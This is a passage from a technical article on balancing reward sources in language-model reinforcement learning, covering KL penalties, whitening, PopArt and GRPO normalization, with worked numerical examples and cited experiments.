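so a larger share multiplies a category's reward and its penalty alike. Making safety prompts eight-ninths of the batch would balance the reward gradients, but it would leave the safety prompts' KL price eight times as high as that of the helpfulness prompts. Multiplying the safety scores by eight corrects both.

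The tradeoff between reward and the KL penalty matters more with a large $\beta$ and long training, because the model gets closer to the optimum. DeepSeek used a $\beta$ of 0.001 in the first stage of *DeepSeek-R1*. At that value, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by $e^{1000}$ at the optimum, and any real run stops far short of that. The effective weight in the gradient then matters much more than the tradeoff, which doesn't exist without a KL penalty.

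Many developers do not keep $\beta$ fixed. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), they often adjust it during training to hold the divergence near a target. This compensates for a scale that all the sources share, since larger scores lead to more drift and so to a higher $\beta$. It can make a difference between sources worse. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, the ideal model's divergence on a category would be

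$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{s_k^2}{2\beta^2}$$

or 64 times as much on the helpfulness prompts as on the safety prompts. The helpfulness prompts would then use up nearly all of what Lambert calls the KL budget. A controller that measures the average drift would raise $\beta$ in response, and the higher price would also hold back the safety prompts, which had hardly moved.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if a developer trains to the optimum, makes the result the new reference model and repeats this $k$ times, the final optimum is the one for $\beta/k$. The factor of eight therefore means that the safety judge would need eight such rounds to change the model as much, relative to the spread of its scores, as the helpfulness model does in one. The equivalence between resets and a lower $\beta$ applies to the ideal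 solution, not to the training that leads to it. In the paper's experiments, the two methods gave similar reward-model scores, but resets produced significantly better responses by the measure of true quality.

### Why the optimizer does not correct the ratio

Language-model developers rarely apply the raw gradient. Most use Adam or a close variant, which rescales the step for every parameter:

$$\theta_i \;\leftarrow\; \theta_i + \eta\, \frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i} + \epsilon}$$

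Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m_i$ is a running average of the gradient for parameter $i$, $v_i$ is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a developer multiplies every score from every source by eight in a run without a KL penalty, both $m_i$ and $\sqrt{v_i}$ grow eightfold, so the step stays the same. Gradient clipping, which shrinks the gradient whenever its length exceeds a limit, also cancels a common factor once the limit applies. A developer can therefore rescale all the rewards by the same factor and see almost no difference in training.

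Neither Adam nor gradient clipping restores the balance if only one source's scores are too large. Both act after the two categories' gradients have been added, and dividing the sum by a number leaves their proportions unchanged. In the example, the sum is $1.0\,g_{\text{help}} + 0.125\,g_{\text{safe}}$. Suppose the two unit-scale gradients have length 1 and are perpendicular, and the clipping limit is 0.1. The safety part of the clipped gradient then has length 0.012. It would have length 0.071 if the helpfulness scores had a spread of only 0.25, like the safety scores. The larger helpfulness scores shrink the safety part by a factor of almost six, though the safety scores are unchanged.

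Adam rescales each parameter's step separately, so a parameter that only the safety prompts affect gets a full-sized step however small the safety scores are. This only partly offsets the difference in score scale, because the two categories train the same network and most parameters receive gradients from both. A badly placed baseline also shortens Adam's steps, because the variance it adds enlarges $v_i$.

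### A failure with different rewards on different datasets

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that giving different datasets different rewards was "catastrophic", which could be read as evidence of damage from scale mismatch. The researchers trained a judge that reads two responses, writes a critique and names the better one. The basic reward was 1 if the judge chose the response that people had preferred and 0 otherwise. Because a judge can guess the right answer and justify it badly, the researchers added a bonus of up to 1 point for a correct choice whose critique made the same main arguments as a human's.

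They randomly split HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written critiques, in half. In the run they call a naive combination, they added the bonus on one half and gave only the basic reward on the other. In other runs, a second network called MetaRM predicted the bonus for the half without human critiques. Each run used GRPO for 150 steps. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks for judges built on two small models.

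| Training | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.521 | 0.576 |
| Bonus on one half only | 0.535 | 0.617 |
| Predicted bonus on the other half, fixed predictor | 0.549 | 0.627 |
| Predicted bonus on the other half, predictor updated during training | 0.555 | 0.636 |

The naive combination still improved on the untrained models by 1.3 and 4.1 percentage points and finished about two points behind the best run in the table, so "catastrophic" is a strong word for these results. The researchers base the word on a separate chart, where the naive combination did worse than a run with the basic reward on both halves of the data, meaning that adding better information to one half had made the judge worse.

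The experiment does not show that scale was the cause. The two rewards differed in range by at most a factor of two, and GRPO divided each prompt's scores by their standard deviation, which removes any constant factor. The researchers attribute the result to conflicting reward signals, which fits the design better. Since the split was random, the judge saw the same kinds of prompt in both halves, but the quality of its critique counted in only one of them. The bonus may also have shifted the balance in a way that normalization can't undo. When all eight sampled judgments on a prompt named the right response, the basic reward was identical for all of them and gave no gradient, but the bonus could still separate good critiques from bad ones. The researchers did not isolate scale, which would have required multiplying one half's rewards by a constant, keeping the criteria the same and leaving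 out the division by the standard deviation.

A run with summed rewards gives more direct evidence that a difference in scale can let one reward dominate another. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines a voting-based reward between 0 and 1 with a reward for the model's certainty about its own text, whose scale depends on vocabulary size. When the researchers added the two before normalizing, the certainty reward contributed roughly ten times as much to each token's gradient as the voting reward did, and the trained model's accuracy fell.

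## Whitening scores by batch, by source and by category

Whitening is the usual first remedy for an imbalance like the 8-to-1 ratio between the helpfulness and safety scores. It subtracts a mean from every score and divides by a standard deviation:

$$r'(x,y) = \frac{r(x,y) - \mu_S}{\sigma_S}$$

Here $S$ is the set of scores from which the developer computes the two statistics. It might be the whole batch, or all the scores from one reward source or for one category of prompt. The choice of $S$ determines whether whitening changes the balance between categories.

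### One mean and one standard deviation for the whole batch

Suppose half the responses in a batch answer helpfulness prompts and half answer safety prompts, with within-prompt spreads of 2.0 and 0.25 as before. The helpfulness scores average 3. The safety judge this time gives partial marks between 0 and 1, and its scores average 0.6. For simplicity, assume every prompt in a category has the same mean score.

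The batch mean is then 1.8. The pooled variance is the average of the two variances plus the square of half the distance between the two means:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{2.0^2 + 0.25^2}{2} + \left(\frac{3 - 0.6}{2}\right)^2 = 2.03 + 1.44 = 3.47, \qquad \sigma = 1.86$$

| | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Raw mean | 3 | 0.6 |
| Raw spread | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Mean after pooled whitening | 0.64 | −0.64 |
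| Spread after pooled whitening | 1.07 | 0.13 |
| Mean after whitening by category | 0 | 0 |
| Spread after whitening by category | 1 | 1 |

Pooled whitening divides the scores in both categories by 1.86, so the ratio between their spreads stays at 8 to 1. Subtracting a shared mean also leaves the offset between the two sources in place. Even a perfect safety score of 1 becomes −0.43, and this offset adds noise unless a baseline for each prompt removes it.

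The pooled divisor also depends on the offset between the sources, which preference training leaves arbitrary. If the helpfulness model added 3 points to each of its scores, the pooled standard deviation would rise from 1.86 to 3.05, and the whitened spread of both categories would shrink by 39%. Any KL penalty would then weigh more heavily relative to the reward on all prompts, even though no response had become better or worse.

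Pooled whitening keeps the overall scale of the rewards near 1, so the learning rate and KL coefficient remain roughly suitable when a developer replaces a reward model partway through a project.

### Llama 2's routed reward rule

Meta used whitening for this purpose in 2023, when it trained the chat version of its Llama 2 models. Its developers built separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because a single model had difficulty doing well on both. They also tagged the prompts in their dataset that might draw out unsafe responses. During PPO, the score of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ was

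$$R_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is tagged, or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $R_s$ and $R_h$ are the safety and helpfulness scores, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1 by the function $\sigma(z)$ of the Bradley-Terry model. Meta chose the threshold of 0.15 on its safety test set, where it had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55. In other words, 89% of the responses below the threshold really were unsafe, but 45% of the unsafe responses scored above it. On an untagged prompt, those responses would have received an ordinary helpfulness score.

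The combined score then went through two further steps:

$$\tilde R_c = \operatorname{whiten}\big(\operatorname{logit}(R_c)\big), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The logit recovers the reward model's original unbounded score. This matters most near the ends of the range. Scores of 0.95 and 0.99 differ by only 0.04, but their logits are 2.94 and 4.60. Meta whitened the scores last, after the rule had picked one for each response. Meta said whitening was meant to make training more stable and to balance the reward properly against the KL penalty, whose coefficient was 0.01 for the smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones.

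Both reasons concern the overall scale, but whitening the scores of both reward models together doesn't change the ratio between their spreads. If safety logits varied half as much as helpfulness logits within a prompt, tagged prompts would have had half the weight per prompt that Meta's data mixture implied. The mismatch may have been mild, since Meta built both models from its own chat models and trained them with the same type of loss. However, the loss included an extra term that increased the required gap between two responses when annotators had called one of them "significantly better", so each model's spread also depended on how often annotators used that label in its training data.

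Another difficulty is that two responses to the same untagged prompt can get scores from different reward models, because the choice of model depends on the response as well as the prompt. Suppose one response has a safety score of 0.14, so the rule gives it a logit of −1.82. Another is a needless refusal with a safety score of 0.95 and a helpfulness score of 0.10, so the rule gives it a logit of −2.20. The response with the low safety score outranks the refusal, and whitening preserves that order. The logit also jumps at the safety threshold. A response with a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets −1.75 if its safety score is 0.148 and +2.20 if its safety score is 0.152.

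Whitening each reward model's scores separately would correct the balance between tagged and untagged prompts, but it would not reliably fix the ranking of responses to untagged prompts. It would set each model's average score to zero, and an average safety score is not necessarily worth the same as an average helpfulness score. If a flagged response should always rank below the other responses to the same prompt, the developer has to set its score below theirs.

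### Separate statistics for each source or category

Whitening by source uses a separate mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ for each reward source, and whitening by category uses separate ones for each kind of prompt. In the running example each category has its own source, so the two methods give the same result. Both divide the helpfulness scores by 2.0 and the safety scores by 0.25, which makes the ratio of their standard deviations 1 to 1.

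The methods differ when one source scores several categories. A helpfulness model might have a within-prompt spread of 3 on requests for stories and 1 on factual questions. Whitening by source divides both by the same number, so a story prompt still counts three times as much as a factual one. Whitening by category removes that difference but requires a label for every prompt, and the choice of labels is partly subjective. A developer who splits the factual questions into history and science gets two divisors instead of one.

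Several recent training recipes normalize by category, though mostly to balance different kinds of checkable task rather than helpfulness against safety. *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), which describes a model for reasoning over very long documents, subtracts the mean score for each prompt and then divides by the standard deviation of all the scores for that task in the batch:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(\text{all scores for the task in the batch})}$$

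The researchers compared this divisor with others on a 4-billion-parameter model. They sampled equal numbers of prompts from five types of task, such as multiple-choice questions and calculations over a collection of documents. The table shows the average score on six benchmarks.

| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 52.79 |
| GRPO, which divides by each prompt's own standard deviation | 56.07 |
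| GRPO with equal numbers of prompts per task | 56.86 |
| The same, with one standard deviation for the batch | 57.45 |
| The same, with one standard deviation per task | 58.62 |

Moving from a pooled divisor to one per task added 1.17 points. Most of the gain came from MRCR, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find specific passages in a long conversation, where the score rose from 48.43 to 53.23. Three other benchmarks improved and two got worse, by 0.75 and 1.99 points. MRCR resembles the training task whose scores vary continuously between 0 and 1, while the question-answering tasks mostly give 0 or 1. This fits the idea that a pooled divisor treats the two kinds of reward unequally. The researchers also suggest that the larger divisor helped by preventing excessively large updates, which would mean that some of the gain over ordinary GRPO is unrelated to the balance between tasks.

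*Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) also trains on long documents with balanced sampling and per-task normalization. Replacing both with ordinary GRPO lowered the average score from 57.58 to 56.05 and each of the seven benchmark scores by 0.2 to 2.9 points. The test does not separate the effects of the two changes. In the QwenLong comparison, balanced sampling alone accounted for 0.79 of the 2.55 points gained over GRPO.

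A larger effect appears in work on agents, language models that act over many steps. *AgentRL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained one model on five tasks, including online shopping, database queries and household chores in a text game. It whitened the advantages of all the tokens in each task's part of the batch, and reports that without this step the model learned the tasks at different rates. The average success rate was 65.0% for the full method, 60.7% in the table row for removing a separate sampling technique, and 59.4% in the row for removing normalization. The table does not specify whether the last row also leaves out the sampling technique. If it leaves out only normalization, then normalization added 5.6 points. If it leaves out both, normalization added 1.3.

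*MedGRPO* (2025) rescales rewards for medical video with a curve fitted to each combination of dataset and task, so that a response of median quality gets the same reward everywhere. The median raw score for locating objects in video frames was about 0.5 on one dataset and 0.12 on another. GRPO subtracts each prompt's mean reward, so shifting a whole distribution up or down doesn't change the average update, although stretching it can. This conflicts with the researchers' claim that equal medians remove bias from the gradient. Equal medians do matter for the format penalty, which multiplies the reward by 0.4 when the output has an invalid format. On raw scores, this penalty would subtract 0.30 points from a median response on the easier dataset and 0.07 on the harder one.

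### Differences between prompts inflate the divisor

Whitening by category shares a weakness with Yan and colleagues' scheme: its divisor includes the differences between prompts. The running example hides this by giving every prompt in a category the same mean. In general, the variance of a category's scores has two parts, one from differences between the prompts' means and one from differences within prompts:

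$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{between}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{within}}^2$$

Only the within-prompt part tells the model which response to prefer, but whitening divides by the total.

If one category's scores have a between-prompt spread of 3 and a within-prompt spread of 1, their total spread is $\sqrt{9+1} = 3.16$, and whitening reduces the useful within-prompt spread to 0.32. A second category with the same within-prompt spread but no variation between prompts keeps a useful spread of 1. In a batch with equal numbers of both, the first category gets 24% of the weight and the second gets 76%, even though their scores were equally informative and whitening gave both a standard deviation of 1.

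Some of the variation between prompts reflects real differences in difficulty. For example, two pass/fail categories could each have an overall pass rate of 50%, with every prompt at 50% in the first, and half the prompts at 90% and half at 10% in the second. Both have a total standard deviation of 0.5, but the within-prompt spread is 0.5 in the first and 0.3 in the second, so whitening leaves them with useful spreads of 1 and 0.6. A reward model's scores may vary between prompts just because of arbitrary offsets. Even after standardization, the reward models in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* would have had weights that differed by a factor of up to 1.5.

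A better divisor leaves out the differences between prompts. Lv and colleagues divide by the root mean square of the per-prompt standard deviations within a task. This is the $s_k$ in the formula for the effective category weight, so dividing by it makes each category's weight equal to its share of the prompts. All prompts in a category have the same divisor, so a prompt whose responses differ a lot still counts for more than one whose responses are nearly alike.

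The developer can compute $s_k$ more simply by subtracting each prompt's mean and then taking one standard deviation over all the resulting differences in the category, provided that each prompt has the same number of responses. Normalizing the advantages by task, as Zhang and colleagues do, therefore avoids the problem if those advantages are measured from a baseline for each prompt. Their version counts tokens instead of responses, so long responses have more influence on the divisor.

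Lv and colleagues found that dividing by $s_k$ reduced the variation in average absolute advantage across their nine tasks to 18% of the mean, about half its level under GRPO. Some variation remains because $s_k$ equalizes the root mean square of the advantages, and the average absolute value also depends on the shape of the distribution.

The evidence that this trains a better model is weak. On a 4-billion-parameter model, the benchmark average rose from 62.2 with GRPO to 63.0 with the full method, which also reweights prompts by difficulty. One benchmark gained 4.5 points and another lost 2.0. The method estimates difficulty by mixing each prompt's own average with the average for its task. With only the prompt's average the score was 61.5, and with only the task's it was 61.3. Both scores are below GRPO's, even though both runs used the new divisor. The researchers did not report a run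 with the new divisor and no reweighting, so the 0.8-point gain can't be attributed to better-balanced tasks.

### PopArt and running statistics

Keeping separate statistics for each task comes from work on game-playing agents, where rewards differ much more in scale. An earlier DeepMind agent, DQN, clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1, so a ghost worth up to 1,600 points in Ms. Pac-Man counted the same as a single point in Pong. Clipping let one set of training parameters work for many games, but it changed the agent's goal from earning the highest total to collecting as many rewards as possible.

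Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, replaced clipping with running statistics in a method called Pop-Art. Let $G$ be the latest return, meaning the total reward that the agent collects from some point onwards. The method keeps running averages of the return and its square:

$$\mu \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\mu + \alpha G, \qquad \nu \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\nu + \alpha G^2, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\nu - \mu^2}$$

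The number $\alpha$ sets how quickly old returns fade from the statistics. The method updates these statistics with each return before normalizing it, so the normalized return always stays within $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$ of zero. With $\alpha = 0.0001$ the limit is about 100, however extreme the raw return, which limits how much one huge score can disrupt the network.

Changing the statistics creates a problem for the value network, which predicts normalized returns. Suppose its output for some situation is 0.5 when $\mu = 3$ and $\sigma = 2$, which stands for a return of 4. If the statistics move to 3.5 and 2.5, the same output stands for 4.75, and the prediction has changed without any learning. Pop-Art therefore adjusts the weights $w$ and bias $b$ of the network's last layer at the same moment, where primes mark new values:

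$$w' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}$$

The output becomes 0.2, which still stands for 4. The name abbreviates "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets".

Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, gave each task its own $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$, and its own output from the value network. The advantage for task $i$ is then the ordinary one divided by that task's standard deviation:

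$$A = \frac{G - V_i(x)}{\sigma_i}$$

A single agent trained on 57 Atari games. In the table, 0% is random play and 100% is human-level play.

| Median score over 57 games | Without PopArt | With PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped rewards | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Original rewards | 0.3% | 107.0% |

With the original rewards, the agent without PopArt learned almost nothing on the median game. This is strong evidence that differences in scale can ruin training on many tasks at once, especially because the researchers tuned both agents' settings automatically during training. With clipped rewards, PopArt nearly doubled the score. Clipping limits the size of each reward but not how often rewards arrive, so returns still differed between games. The numbers do not carry over directly to language models, whose reward sources rarely differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

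*Return-based Scaling* (2021) proposed a simpler alternative with no settings to tune. It divides the value network's prediction errors by a single scale, computed from statistics of the rewards and returns.

A developer using PPO on a language model can apply PopArt with one value output for each prompt category. This also corrects the imbalance in the value network's loss. It still has the weakness of total spread, because $\sigma_i$ measures the variation of all returns in a task, including differences between situations.

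### Fixed, running and per-batch statistics

Yan and colleagues' scheme scores a common dataset once and keeps the means and standard deviations, so the reward function stays the same throughout training. A response gets the same score at step 1,000 as at step 10, so the developer can tell whether the model has improved. A variant that takes the statistics from the starting model's own responses fits the training prompts better, but those statistics also go out of date.

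If the divisor is fixed at the start of training and the pass/fail safety judge's pass rate then rises from 93% to 99%, the judge's normalized spread falls from 1 to 0.4. If the helpfulness spread stays the same, the safety prompts' effective weight drops from 50% to 29%. Hessel and colleagues argue that no fixed normalization can work for their agents, because the size and frequency of rewards change as an agent learns to collect more of them.

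Statistics recomputed for each batch follow such changes immediately but are very noisy for rare categories. In the dataset of Lv and colleagues, ranking and summarization tasks each make up 0.5% of the samples, and a batch has 128 prompts. If the prompts arrive at random, about half of all batches contain no summarization prompt, and about 70% of the rest contain exactly one. With only one, the divisor for the task is the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards, so normalization by category becomes GRPO's normalization by prompt.

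Noise is also a problem when most responses get the same score. At a pass rate of 99%, a batch of 64 safety responses has no failures 53% of the time, so the standard deviation is zero and there is nothing to learn from. If one response fails, whitening gives it a score of −7.9. If four fail, each gets −3.9, so each failure counts about half as much. Drawing a fixed number of prompts from every category, as *QwenLong-L1.5* does, guarantees a reasonable sample of each. With 128 prompts in a batch and five task types, each type has about 25. Fixing the numbers also overrides the proportions in the dataset.

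Running averages reduce this noise by using many batches, but they react more slowly. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and one update per batch, they mostly reflect the last hundred or so batches. Like per-batch statistics, they still amplify differences in scores as those differences become rarer. At a pass rate of 99%, a failed response gets a whitened score of about −10, compared with −3.6 at the start. This is useful if the remaining failures are real. But if the judge wrongly fails 1% of safe responses, all the remaining failures may be its mistakes, and normalization gives them as much total weight as the real failures had at the start. A lower limit on the divisor prevents this. With a limit of 0.2, a failure never scores below −5, and the safety category gradually loses weight once the model has mostly learned it.

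### Stating the weights

Once the scales are equal, the effective weight of each category is its share of the prompts. A developer who wants a different balance has to set it explicitly, with a weight $\lambda_k$ on each category's normalized scores:

$$A = \lambda_k\, \frac{r(x,y) - \bar r(x)}{s_k}, \qquad w_k = \frac{p_k \lambda_k}{\sum_j p_j \lambda_j}$$

With equal numbers of helpfulness and safety prompts, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give safety 30% of the update. Van Hasselt and colleagues describe this as a benefit of normalization, which separates a component's natural size from its importance.

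The raw scores also carried implicit weights. A team that reached a good balance by trial and error with the 8-to-1 sources was giving safety 11% of the update. If it switches on whitening by category and changes nothing else, safety's share rises to 50%, and the model may start refusing harmless requests. To keep the old balance, the team would have to give safety one eighth the weight of helpfulness.

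Whitening also changes how strong the KL penalty is relative to the scores. At $\beta = 1$, scoring one spread higher now multiplies a response's relative probability by $e$, or 2.72, in both categories. In the pass/fail example, the share of unsafe responses at the optimum would be about 0.13%, compared with 2.6% on raw scores. A weight changes the penalty's relative strength again because it multiplies the scores. At $\lambda_k = 0.5$, the penalty is twice as strong relative to the spread.

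A model can learn some categories faster than others even when all have equal weights. *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes Zhang and colleagues' normalization for ignoring how much the model is still exploring on each task and how far its learning has progressed. A category that the model has nearly mastered may need less weight than one it has barely begun to learn, but the standard deviation of the scores can't distinguish the two, because a pass/fail source has the same spread at a pass rate of 10% as at 90%.

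## Normalizing scores among the responses to one prompt

GRPO needs no category labels or running averages, because it normalizes each score using the mean and standard deviation of the scores for the same prompt. The scale of a reward source therefore doesn't matter as long as one source scores all the responses to that prompt, but some prompts and categories can still influence training more than others.

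### What the division removes

Multiply all the scores for a prompt by a positive number $a$ and add an offset $b$. The mean changes to $a\bar r + b$ and the standard deviation to $a\sigma$, so the advantage of response $i$ is

$$\frac{(a r_i + b) - (a \bar r + b)}{a\,\sigma} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

which is what it was before. The cover-letter scores of 6 and −2 become +1 and −1, and so do the nerve-agent scores of 1 and 0. The eightfold difference disappears without anyone having to measure it. Since $a$ and $b$ can differ from one prompt to the next, GRPO also removes the arbitrary offsets that inflate the divisor in whitening by category.

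The scale cancels only if one source scores the whole group, which Llama 2's rule did not guarantee on untagged prompts. The KL penalty must also stay out of the scores, as in GRPO, which puts it in a separate loss term. If a developer subtracts the penalty from each score before normalizing, multiplying the source's scores by eight leaves the penalty unchanged, so the normalized scores change.

Division by the standard deviation also fixes the size of the advantages. For any group whose scores are not all equal, the mean squared advantage is

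$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i^2 = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2 = 1$$

This assumes the standard deviation is computed by dividing by $G$. Lv and colleagues divide by $G-1$, which lowers the result to 0.875 in groups of eight, but the factor is the same for every prompt.

If a safety judge passes seven of eight responses to a dangerous prompt, the mean score is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The unsafe response gets an advantage of −2.65 and each safe one gets +0.38. The squared advantages must add up to 8, the number of responses, and the unsafe response accounts for 7 of that total.

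### Groups with identical scores

When all the responses to a prompt get the same score, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. If 80% of safety prompts yield only safe responses, only the other 20% contribute. A helpfulness model with continuous scores almost never produces a complete tie. If there were equal numbers of safety and helpfulness prompts, and every group of responses that isn't tied had equal influence, safety would account for $0.2/(1 + 0.2)$, or about 17%, of the reward part of the update.

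It doesn't take an unusual judge to produce this many ties. If responses pass independently with probability $q$, the chance that a whole group gets the same score is

$$q^G + (1-q)^G$$

which is 80% for groups of eight at a pass rate of 97.3%. On raw scores, such a judge would have about 7.5% of the weight against a helpfulness spread of 2. GRPO therefore more than doubles safety's share, but leaves it far below the half that the developer intended.

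The gradient is also zero when every response in a group is unsafe and they all get the same score. If a certain wording of a dangerous request always gets the model to comply, GRPO has no safe response to reinforce, so the model doesn't learn to refuse.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) estimates how common ties are in mathematics, using Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with 64 recorded attempts at each by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Ties would occur in 59% of groups of four, 44% of groups of eight, and 17% of groups of 64. The model solved 11.2% of the problems either every time or never, so the estimate counts those as tied at any group size.

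How often a prompt's responses receive different scores can matter more than the size of their advantages when they do. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), which used groups of eight responses, easy prompts contributed to an average of 5.26 training steps per run and a harder set to 2.14. Among the groups that contributed, the average factor $1/\sigma$ was only 17% larger for the harder set.

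Groups that contribute don't all have the same influence either, even though their mean squared advantage is the same. For scores of 0 and 1, Bay and Yearick prove that the GRPO update from one group is exactly

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average log-probability gradients of the passing and failing responses. Dividing by $\sigma$ cancels only one of the two factors of $\sigma$ that the update would otherwise contain. The group with one unsafe response in eight has a $\sigma$ of 0.33, and an even split has 0.5. If the difference between the two averages is the same size in both groups, the first has about two thirds of the second's influence.

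This identity shows that GRPO does little to keep updates from shrinking in a safety category where the model already passes nearly every time. If the pass rate rises from 93% to 99% on every safety prompt while $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ stays fixed, the share of groups of eight with tied scores rises from 56% to 92%, and the average GRPO update shrinks by a factor of 6.1. Without the division by the standard deviation, it would shrink by a factor of 6.6. With very large groups, the GRPO update would shrink by a factor of only 2.6. In a group of eight, a rare failure is nearly always the only one and gets the same normalized score of −2.65 each time, so the total update depends mainly on how often failures occur.

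Larger groups would help. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group of eight gives 93% of the large-group update on a prompt with a 50% pass rate, but only 54% at a pass rate of 5% or 95%. Reaching 95% of the large-group update takes 11 responses at a 50% pass rate and 69 at 5% or 95%. A developer could therefore sample more responses for safety prompts than for others, which would take proportionately more computing.

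Another remedy is to discard tied groups and sample new prompts until the batch is full, which is a feature of a training method called DAPO. If the program draws the replacements from all categories, however, the batch fills up with the categories that tie least. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, instead set a target number of usable prompts for each task and keep sampling until they reach it or run out of budget. To save time, they sample each task more heavily from the start by a factor of

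$$\frac{1}{1-\rho_k}$$

up to a limit, where $\rho_k$ is the task's recent share of tied groups. For safety prompts that tie 80% of the time, the factor is five.

In Ramesh and colleagues' experiment with nine puzzle tasks, accuracy on the worst task was 16 percentage points higher than with GRPO and 6 points higher than with DAPO, though at a setting that gave up some average accuracy. The method also raises the weight of tasks on which the model does badly or improves slowly, so these gains don't measure the effect of the sampler alone. It bases those weights partly on the rewards because the GRPO loss can be zero both for tasks the model always fails and for tasks it always solves. All the tasks had checkable answers, and Ramesh and colleagues leave other kinds of reward as an open question.

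### Small differences count in full

GRPO's normalization removes the units of the scores, but it also removes the size of the differences between responses. If a helpfulness model gives four responses −3, 0, 3 and 6, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Four responses scored 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 get exactly the same advantages, even though they might be versions of the same answer and the first group might contain one excellent answer and one useless one.

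This would matter less if scores were exact. Let the real differences in quality within a group have a standard deviation of $\sigma_u$, and let the source add independent errors with a standard deviation of $\tau$. On average, the errors then account for about this share of the squared advantages:

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \tau^2}$$

Scoring errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 account for 0.25% of the variance in a group whose real scores have a standard deviation of 2, and 80% in a group where that figure is 0.05. After dividing by the standard deviation, both groups have a mean squared advantage of 1, so the second group's advantages are as large as the first's but mostly noise. If the developer only subtracts the mean, the second group's errors remain, but they are no larger than the first group's errors and much smaller than its real differences.

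Judges that return whole-number grades have the same problem. If a judge gives its usual grade 75% of the time, like the most consistent ones that Girrbach and colleagues tested, eight equally good responses all get that grade in one group out of ten. In almost all the other groups, GRPO assigns full-sized advantages to responses that do not differ in quality. Independent errors slow learning but cancel over many groups. A slight but consistent bias toward longer refusals would not cancel, and could teach the model to write them.

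*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, also warns that dividing by a small standard deviation can make gradients unstable. Most programs add a constant $\delta$ to the divisor, mainly to avoid dividing by zero. A larger constant would also shrink the normalized scores of noisy groups, but those scores would again depend on each reward's units. With $\delta = 0.5$, the scores in a helpfulness group with a total spread of 0.11 shrink to 18% of their normal size, as intended. Scores in a helpfulness group with a spread of 2 keep 80% of their size, but those in a safety group with one unsafe response in eight keep only 40%, even though they reflect a real failure.

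### Why Dr. GRPO drops the standard deviation

In 2025, Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued that the division does not belong in GRPO at all. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), keeps only

$$A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

Liu and colleagues start from the goal of maximizing the average reward. Subtracting a suitable baseline doesn't change that goal, but dividing each question's advantages by the standard deviation of its rewards does. This standard deviation is small for questions that the model almost always or almost never answers correctly, so the division gives them more weight. Liu and colleagues call this a question-level difficulty bias. Whitening over a whole batch avoids it because all questions then share one divisor.

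For scores of 0 and 1 and large groups, it is possible to write down the goal that GRPO pursues instead. Where Dr. GRPO follows the gradient of the pass rate $q$, GRPO follows

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \nabla_\theta\big(2 \arcsin \sqrt{q}\,\big)$$

A small rise in the pass rate therefore gets a weight of 2 at a pass rate of 50%, and 4.6 at 5% or 95%. This may be an advantage on safety prompts, where a rise from 98% to 99% halves the number of unsafe responses. GRPO with large groups gives that rise about four times the weight of a rise from 50% to 51%.

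GRPO favours lopsided groups only in comparison with Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, a group split 7 to 1 has 66% of the influence of an evenly split group, compared with 44% under Dr. GRPO. The average absolute advantage is 0.66 in the 7-to-1 group and 1 in the even one, and by Bay and Yearick's identity the whole update is smaller too. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, overstates the bias when it warns that the 7-to-1 group gets inflated advantages and so more emphasis than the even one. That is true only of the odd response out, whose advantage is 2.65.

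Small groups weaken the bias further. Bay and Yearick calculate that if groups were very large, very easy and very hard Big-Math problems (pass rates above 90% or below 10%) would contribute 24.7% of the gradient with the division and 13.9% without it. In a simulation with groups of eight, these problems contributed 17.0% with the division and 14.3% without it.

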